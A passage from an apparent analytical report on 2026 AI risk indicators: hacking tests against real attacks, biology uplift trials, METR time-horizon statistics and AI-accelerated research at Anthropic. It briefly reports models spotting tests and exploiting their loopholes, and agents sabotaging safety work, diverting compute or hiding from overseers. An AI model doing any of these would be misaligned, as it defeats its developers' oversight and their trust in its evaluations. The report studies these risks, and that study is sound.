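GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. These gaps may be due to chance, but they are a reason to be cautious about difficulty ratings. If the ratings do not match how difficult the tasks are for models, a model that fails an "easy" task could still pass a "hard" one, so evaluators cannot safely stop testing at the first failure.

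### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict access and start a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software first. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was about as good on several hacking tests and that its launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished the skill of finding a flaw in software from that of writing an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack.

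Epoch AI judged the improvement in exploits to be real and large, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because spending on the search had jumped along with the number of reported flaws. That number therefore partly reflects how much searching was done, and the number of flaws found per dollar would be more informative.

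The counts of software flaws have become large. In a statement of research priorities from a conference in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reported an increase of more than 1,000% in flaws found in some critical software. In a speech on 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

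A higher count of flaws found does not necessarily mean more danger, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once the developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. The danger comes from flaws that attackers find first and from the time between a fix's release and its installation.

*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a paper from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) and cyber agency (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which specialists used AI to search the government's public code for unknown flaws. They did this because a model that scores well on tests will not necessarily find and fix flaws in real software.

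### From test scores to attacks

In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. By September software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that officials still had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws at the start of November. Someone who looked only at attacks could reasonably have called the spring's test results a false alarm.

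On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using software designed to test a client's defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one of these programs, Artex, against the European Commission. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

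The NCSC's November statements are compatible if attackers used AI more often against familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, without exploiting more of the newly discovered flaws. The rise began in September, but this lagging indicator did not reach the public until more than two months later.

### The PHP flaws of October

The best-known test of whether AI-discovered flaws would lead to disaster came in October, after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on someone else's server. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the worldwide rush to install the fixes.

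Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Some Japanese banks went offline, although Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no attempts succeed and that Germany's cyber agency had found the flaws harder to exploit than expected.

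A day later, Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, reported that criminals controlling large networks of hijacked devices had joined the attacks. Researchers had also found a way around one of the defences that made the flaws hard to exploit. There was still no confirmed break-in. Confirmation came within days, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of a mass compromise. On 28 October Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers with links to China had attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government.

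In one fortnight, attackers made millions of attempts and are known to have compromised 24 firewalls. Attempts are easy to automate, so their number reflects attackers' interest more than danger. The number of compromised firewalls is a better measure of harm, but it is a minimum because careful intruders try to avoid discovery.

In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether there had been an emergency or an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins cannot settle this, because the flaws may have been too difficult for most attackers to exploit, or defenders may have fixed enough servers in time. When people act on a warning, they can prevent the harm that would have shown it was right. Investigators could separate the two explanations by comparing servers whose owners installed the fixes immediately with similar ones whose owners waited. If the late ones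 were broken into no more often, the difficulty of the exploit probably protected them.

### How much warning the tests gave

If AISI's April result counts as the warning, the first real attacks came three to six months later. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September, and hackers exploited the PHP flaws in October. That much warning would be useful, since a company can replace old equipment or speed up its repairs in that time, though a government would struggle to pass a law.

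However, these attacks match the alarm only loosely. The Hugging Face breach is the closest match, because a model with its safeguards off attacked a real network, much as one had in the simulations. The PHP flaws are a poor match because, although AI helped to find them, a person can exploit a published flaw without AI.

AI was already contributing to real attacks in the autumn, before freely available models could pass The Last Ones, AISI's test of whether a model can take over a network unaided. In August, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the test as Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder, and Opus 4.5 had never finished it. Some attackers may have had illegal access to stronger models, but many were probably using ones that would have failed the test.

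For harm of this kind, the cost of an attack may be a better leading indicator than whether a model can complete it. The median cost of beating Zero Energy was 61% lower with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra. Both models succeeded every time, so a pass-or-fail score would show no difference between them. Computing is only part of an attacker's total cost, but it is the part that AI reduces fastest.

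Defenders also have some time to prepare before open models catch up with the leading closed ones, whose developers can restrict access and monitor use. AISI put this delay at about seven months on The Last Ones, while the NCSC uses an estimate of four to six months and expects open models to reach abilities similar to those of the Astra models during 2027. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give a range of 3 to 12 months for AI abilities in general. AISI published the Zero Energy results two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which was too late for the published results to inform the launch but early enough to help defenders prepare for open models with the same ability.

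Evaluators are struggling to build tests that stay ahead of the models. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models beat it on first use. AISI had also repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could manage doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An evaluator who starts building a new test only after the old one becomes too easy may have no useful test to run in the meantime.

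One year of rising hacking-test scores followed by rising attacks is weak evidence that the tests predict attacks. Almost everything about AI increased in 2026, including the number of users, so a count of users would have "predicted" the autumn attacks too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, it will be hard to show that hacking tests predict attacks better than general measures of AI progress. Researchers would need to find cases where the two diverge, such as a model that is unusually good at hacking for its general ability, and see which measure better predicts attacks.

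### Knowledge tests and a laboratory trial

There is no comparable series of biological attacks to check test scores against. The early warnings came from written tests. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about solving laboratory problems in the experts' own specialties. This suggests that a novice could get expert-level advice from o3, but many biological procedures also depend on manual skill and experience, which written answers can't provide.

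Between June and August 2025 the research group Active Site tested whether the advice helped. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both had eight weeks to complete tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed the work without knowing who was in which group.

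*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Neither this difference nor those on individual tasks were statistically significant.

The result becomes more informative as a ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. In this trial,

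$$U = \frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

A value of 1 means that AI made no difference. The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few successes, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 2.8. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, but it cannot exclude a doubling. The researchers would have needed about 1,050 participants, roughly seven times as many as they had, to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

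How much it matters if the chance of success doubles depends on how many people would try and how likely they were to succeed before. If 10 people in a country would attempt to make a pathogen and each has a 0.1% chance of success, doubling that chance raises the expected number of successes from 0.01 to 0.02. Many governments would want to know about such an increase if the pathogen could kill millions.

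Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures, which hints at a smaller benefit, although the differences were not statistically significant. This pattern is much weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent, in which case it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The same people produced all the results, and someone who is careful at one task is probably careful at the next.

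### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

The written test and the trial measured different things. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study of uplift include people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. A written test covers only the model working alone. The Active Site trial compared people working with and without the model. The model's knowledge could help participants only if they asked the right question, recognised a good answer and carried it out. A beginner whose cells have died, for example, may not know enough to describe what went wrong.

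Computer-based trials fall between tests of the model alone and laboratory trials with people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, using several models and several sets of biology problems. Because the participants did no laboratory work, the trial can show whether people get the model's knowledge out of it, but not whether they can use that knowledge to carry out experiments. *From Protocol to Pipette*, a commentary on both this trial and a laboratory trial, treats them as complementary for this reason.

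Even a laboratory trial is only a proxy, since no ethical researcher would have participants make a dangerous pathogen. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers first check whether performance on one harmless task predicts performance on similar ones. They suggest, for example, requiring it to explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on tasks that were not used to build the prediction. Results from a proxy that fails this check should not reassure anyone, and even a proxy that passes has not been shown to predict performance on the real task.

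The Active Site trial probably understates the danger in some ways. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes the participants as undergraduates, whereas a real attacker might have some training, more time than the trial's eight weeks and a much stronger motive. AI might help a half-trained person more than a beginner, because the half-trained person can already do the manual work and lacks only specialist knowledge. But the trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain restricted materials in secret or release anything. It is not obvious which set of differences matters more.

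For the models of mid-2025, the trial deserves more weight than the written tests because it measured people doing the kind of work that worries biosecurity experts. It would have been wrong to predict from o3's score that beginners would suddenly succeed in the laboratory. The developers who added safeguards that year still had good reason to do so. Before the trial's results were available, they could not rule out a large effect, and the safeguards cost far less than a pandemic would.

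### Trials of models that people no longer use

Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By December 2026, their results described models that were more than a year old. Over that time, AI systems had gone from failing to finish The Last Ones to beating Zero Energy in every completed run. Their ability to coach a novice through an experiment may not have improved as quickly, but it would be rash to assume that it stayed the same.

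Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating uplift for new models from cheaper tests. Researchers would fit an equation such as

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

where each $B$ is a model's score on a public test and each $\beta$ shows how much uplift changes when that score changes. Researchers would then run a new trial only as an occasional check, or when the equation predicted a dangerous level. The difficulty is that they need trials of several generations of models to estimate the $\beta$s. One trial provides a single point, and any number of lines pass through it. A relationship that held for weaker models could also break once a model can, for example, watch a video of someone's work and correct it.

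A cheaper option is to repeat the same trial at regular intervals. If Active Site ran the same tasks every year with the current models, the change in uplift would be informative even if nobody knew exactly how the tasks relate to making a weapon. Each trial would need its own internet-only group, because search engines now include AI answers, which may raise the baseline. Researchers could also report progress on intermediate steps, which more participants reach, instead of relying on the roughly 5% who finish.

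Linking uplift to actual attacks still requires judgement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a later repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This implies that they expected other obstacles to limit how much the extra ability raised the risk.

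### What a capability score can still exclude

The gap between scores and real performance extends beyond hacking and biology. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged". Leading systems won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could fail to count objects in a picture. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that testing before release has become less reliable. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could release a dangerous capability without noticing it. A score can be too high because the model found a shortcut or too low because the model did not show what it could do.

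Defenders of capability tests can reply that capability remains a necessary condition. In the five-part formula for catastrophic risk, no factor can exceed 1, so

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le P(C)$$

where $C$ means that some model has the required capability. If evaluators could show convincingly that no model can help a novice make a pathogen, the risk from that pathway would be close to zero, however many people wanted to try and however poor the safeguards were. No other indicator can provide that much reassurance on its own.

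This is a good argument for testing, but it holds only if the test measures the minimum ability needed to cause the harm. The attackers of autumn 2026 didn't need a model that could beat Zero Energy. In biology, a model that can't guide a beginner through the whole process might still help a trained scientist past the one step that had stopped them. A test of the whole process would miss that help, so a model's failure on it would not put an upper limit on the risk.

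The argument also becomes less useful as models improve. Once $P(C)$ is close to 1, the inequality rules out almost nothing, and higher scores cannot raise the estimate much. $P(C)$ reached that point in 2026 for attacks on weakly defended networks. Tests that include the defence are now more useful. AISI plans to start some runs of the next Zero Energy outside the network and others from a foothold inside it, and it has said since April that it wants ranges with monitoring and a real-time response. A model's score on such a range will depend partly on how good the defenders are, so AISI could run the same model against stronger and weaker defences to find out which ones stop it.

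## Trends in autonomy and in AI-run AI research

AISI increasingly believes that hacking skill is largely a by-product of general progress. If so, a measure of general progress could give earlier warning than a test of any one skill. METR publishes the best-known such measure, the length of task that the best models can complete. In November 2026 it reported that this length was still growing exponentially. It also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

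### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) started from the observation that AI agents often had the skill for each step of a job but failed to complete long sequences of steps. METR therefore rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks in its earlier suite and used an expert's figure instead. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Software scores the results, and staff check for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

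$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. A more capable agent has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $p$ is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

$$h_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 4.14$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the horizon is about 120 minutes. On the same curve, the success rate is 80% for tasks of about 24 minutes, so an agent with a two-hour horizon is dependable only on much shorter tasks.

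A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

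The trend comes from plotting each model's horizon against its release date. If the horizon is $h_0$ today and doubles every $D$ months, then after $m$ months it will be

$$h(m) = h_0 \times 2^{m/D}$$

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/3.6}$, or about 10, in a year. A model that can complete a 40-hour task would be followed a year later by one that can complete a 400-hour task, which is ten weeks of full-time work. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated, the later model could complete tasks of only about 131 hours.

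### When the tasks ran out

By the spring of 2026, the best models were completing most of METR's tasks. METR (2026) reported that it had expanded the suite in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But the longest tasks took people only about 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, analysts need both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. If the model fails only a few tasks, some lucky runs can change the estimate a lot.

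Estimates had become very uncertain by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was put at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human completion times were most likely to be guesses for the longest tasks. Small analytical choices also mattered more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical method, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

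The public chart, the best-known indicator of AI autonomy, then had no new points for about six months. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they more than tripled in that time.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's main results, which are that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

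The models did much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the difference to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

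Epoch AI found a similar pattern. Progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which tested models without outside tools, but it had too little early data to be sure.

### What the statistical criticism changes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing the straight line with a flexible curve, or spline, that they estimated from the data:

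$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

They combined this with item-response theory, the statistics examiners use to estimate question difficulty and student ability at the same time. On all 12 measures they tried, their version predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to better than METR's did.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so a model needs only a small improvement to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much larger improvement. Some of the leaps among older models were therefore smaller than they looked on the chart.

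Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that nobody knows the shape of the curve for longer tasks. If it has another flat stretch between 40 and 400 hours, a slightly better model could produce an alarming jump in the horizon. If it is steep there, the horizon could stall while models keep improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, so nobody can directly compare the sizes of two jumps.

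A second reanalysis tested the human times. METR treats the average time for each task as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts and leaves out people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
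| Count people's failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any variation tested | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't affect doubling times, because the ratios between horizons stay the same. It also affects predicted dates less than it seems to, since at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts them by only about 4.3 months. Someone who expects models to reach a given horizon in December might see it in August or the following April.

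The doubling time could be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the error would grow with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

### Shorter horizons inside the companies

The best evidence that METR's chart exaggerates practical autonomy comes from developers' own use of agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks delegated by staff that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon for this work at a few hours, four at most.

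Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that, at 80% success, the horizons forecasters had extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

Part of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Staff may also delegate harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the internal success rate. But Naam's finding about growth is more serious than his finding about level, because the growth rate is the part of METR's chart that held up in the statistical checks. That rate may hold for well-defined software tasks but not for research. METR also found exponential trends in other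 areas, at very different levels, but in a set of video-understanding tasks, the time humans needed was a poor predictor of AI success.

### Faster research at Anthropic

AI's ability to complete long tasks matters most for risk if those tasks include building better AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* ranks measures of how much AI speeds up AI research among the most useful for judging how close dangerous milestones are.

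A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, to study AI-run AI research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures:

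| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Same index under other analytical choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure with all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the data about as well. A single jump would be less worrying than a lasting acceleration, but the redrawn chart includes both.

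METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The public cannot check that guess because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate of a doubled rate is credible as the judgement of a well-placed outsider, but the published benchmark data alone would support a more cautious conclusion.

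Outsiders could have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that released models alone are consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress, but that this view is much harder to maintain when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had studied the question closely, expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

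### What a doubled rate implies about researchers

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes partly from using more computing power and partly from better algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute half, and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, the algorithmic half has to triple:

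$$\frac{1 + 3}{1 + 1} = 2$$

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. She allows for a range of four to nine times, and raises her guess to about ten times because each new discovery is harder than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they get a speed-up of about 12x.

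These labour figures are much less certain than the overall doubling. In July a researcher at METR (2026) guessed that a 3.5x speed-up of researchers would be enough to double overall progress. In April Redwood Research's best guess for the speed-up of Anthropic's staff was about 1.55x.

Cotra thinks better models could speed up the research that produces still better ones. In a simple extrapolation, this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Davidson (2026) is less sure in *Updates from METR report*. He accepts that progress roughly doubled even though the growth of computing power did not accelerate, which counts against the view that a chip shortage would prevent any speed-up. But chips could still become the bottleneck later. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration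 over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### A threshold at twice the old speed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private report in which Anthropic was less confident. The report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

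METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on the review, thought Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

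The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. A company could describe the same data as "below two" or "about two" and give readers different impressions. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the probability that it has crossed the threshold. The word "expect" in the policy is still useful because it lets the company act before the measurements are conclusive.

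### Less warning from every indicator

Faster research affects all the other indicators, because it shortens the time between any given signal and the capability that it warns of. If an indicator gives a signal at horizon $h_s$ and serious harm becomes possible at horizon $h_c$, the lead time is

$$L = D \log_2\left(\frac{h_c}{h_s}\right)$$

Suppose the signal comes at 40 hours, harm becomes possible at 400, and a government needs 12 months to respond. These figures are invented, but they show how the margin disappears:

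| Doubling time | Lead time | Margin after a 12-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23 months | 11 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | None |
| 1.8 months | 6 months | Response comes 6 months late |

Responses to AI progress are slow. AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy network, and Active Site published its laboratory trial about six months after the last experiment. If AI progress doubles in speed, a six-month delay will make a result as out of date as a one-year delay did before.

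Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, call this problem "adaptation lag". They estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare. They also warned that rapid progress inside a company could surprise government institutes, because the institutes tested models only before public release.

AI could also speed up work on safeguards, which would restore some of the lost time. But METR's November results show models improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers, while METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. If that gap persists, AI will speed up the development of more capable models more than it speeds up testing them.

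### Computing power, spending and use

Measures of activity are easier to obtain than measures of capability, and they can carry information about risk under certain conditions.

| Measure | When it is informative about risk | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | When chips limit what developers can train, or how many agents they can run | Better algorithms achieve more with the same chips |
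| Capital spending | When governments need to anticipate computing power, since data centres take time to build | What the owners will use the chips for |
| User numbers | When misuse is common enough to grow with the number of users | A few capable attackers |
| Counts of deployed agents | When someone also knows how often agents fail and what systems they can reach | Agents that companies run only internally |

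Computing power failed as a warning sign of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so a government that watched only compute would have seen nothing unusual. Efficiency gains also weaken legal thresholds based on compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a developer can build the same model with a third of the computation and may fall below the threshold.

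Computing power would become a more informative indicator if Davidson's bottleneck appears, because progress would then depend on how many experiments the available chips can run. A surge in chip supply could then be an early sign of another acceleration.

Revenue is more interesting because customers pay for what models can do for them. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The corresponding doubling times are about 7.2, 5.4 and 4 months. Growth in time horizons has sped up in much the same way. For comparison, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that the 80% horizon doubled every 6.8 months from 2019 to 2025.

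As with hacking tests and general measures of AI progress, comparing time horizons with revenue is most useful when the two diverge. If horizons kept growing but revenue stalled, that would be a reason to suspect that benchmark skills were not carrying over to real work. Revenue could also keep growing even if capabilities stopped improving, as more companies adopted existing models.

Some proposed indicators of research automation measure activity. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers track the volume of code that AI agents write, alongside the agents' ability to do long tasks and staff reports of how helpful they are. The volume of code is the weakest of these indicators. METR points out in its July note that AI may write longer code than people do for the same purpose, and that researchers use it for projects they would never have bothered with before. If AI produces 20 times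 as much code as before, but each line is worth 5% as much, the total value of the code is unchanged.

### What an autonomy trend predicts

The trend has predicted general ability well, although its predictions have tended to be too low. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues projected from METR's chart that agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. Models reached that level by November 2026, though on a new set of tasks. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. The straight extrapolation she started from gave less than 20 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, another analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but November's results showed no sign of that.

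This record is a good reason to use the trend for planning, but it is weaker evidence that the trend will continue, since nobody has a well-tested explanation of it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a large collection of mathematical programming problems and found it useful as a description, but without an underlying explanation of how models solve problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that early evidence from a test called InnovationEval suggests AI cannot yet do so. That is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do the whole job.

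The trend is much less informative about catastrophe. Within the five-part formula for risk, it mainly helps estimate whether a model has the capability, and it does not distinguish between pathways. A model that can finish a week's worth of programming may be a better hacker, but its horizon is little evidence of whether a novice could use it to make a virus. The horizon also doesn't show whether a model obeys its operators or deceives them, and some of the most capable recent models misbehave less often in tests than their predecessors.

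Even for loss of control, which horizon matters depends on the model's plan. A model that can retry after each failure may need only a modest success rate, while one that has to hide from its overseers might have to avoid mistakes almost entirely. With the invented slope used earlier, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours and a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them accurately.

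Research automation is more closely connected to loss of control because it can weaken oversight directly. Clymer and colleagues describe how agents that write training code and run experiments could sabotage safety work or use computing power for their own purposes. They set a threshold where a developer would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. They argue that the developer's staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models before it reaches that threshold. It would therefore be more useful to track how much of that work people still understand than how much of it AI does.

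## Tests of how models behave

A time horizon measures how much work an agent can finish, but not whether it will stay within its permissions. Developers and outside testers use propensity tests to measure how often a model behaves in a harmful or unauthorised way when given the opportunity. In 2026 some of these rates fell sharply even as models became more capable. The models may be behaving better, but newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested, which could lower the rates without improving behaviour outside tests.

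### How a propensity test works

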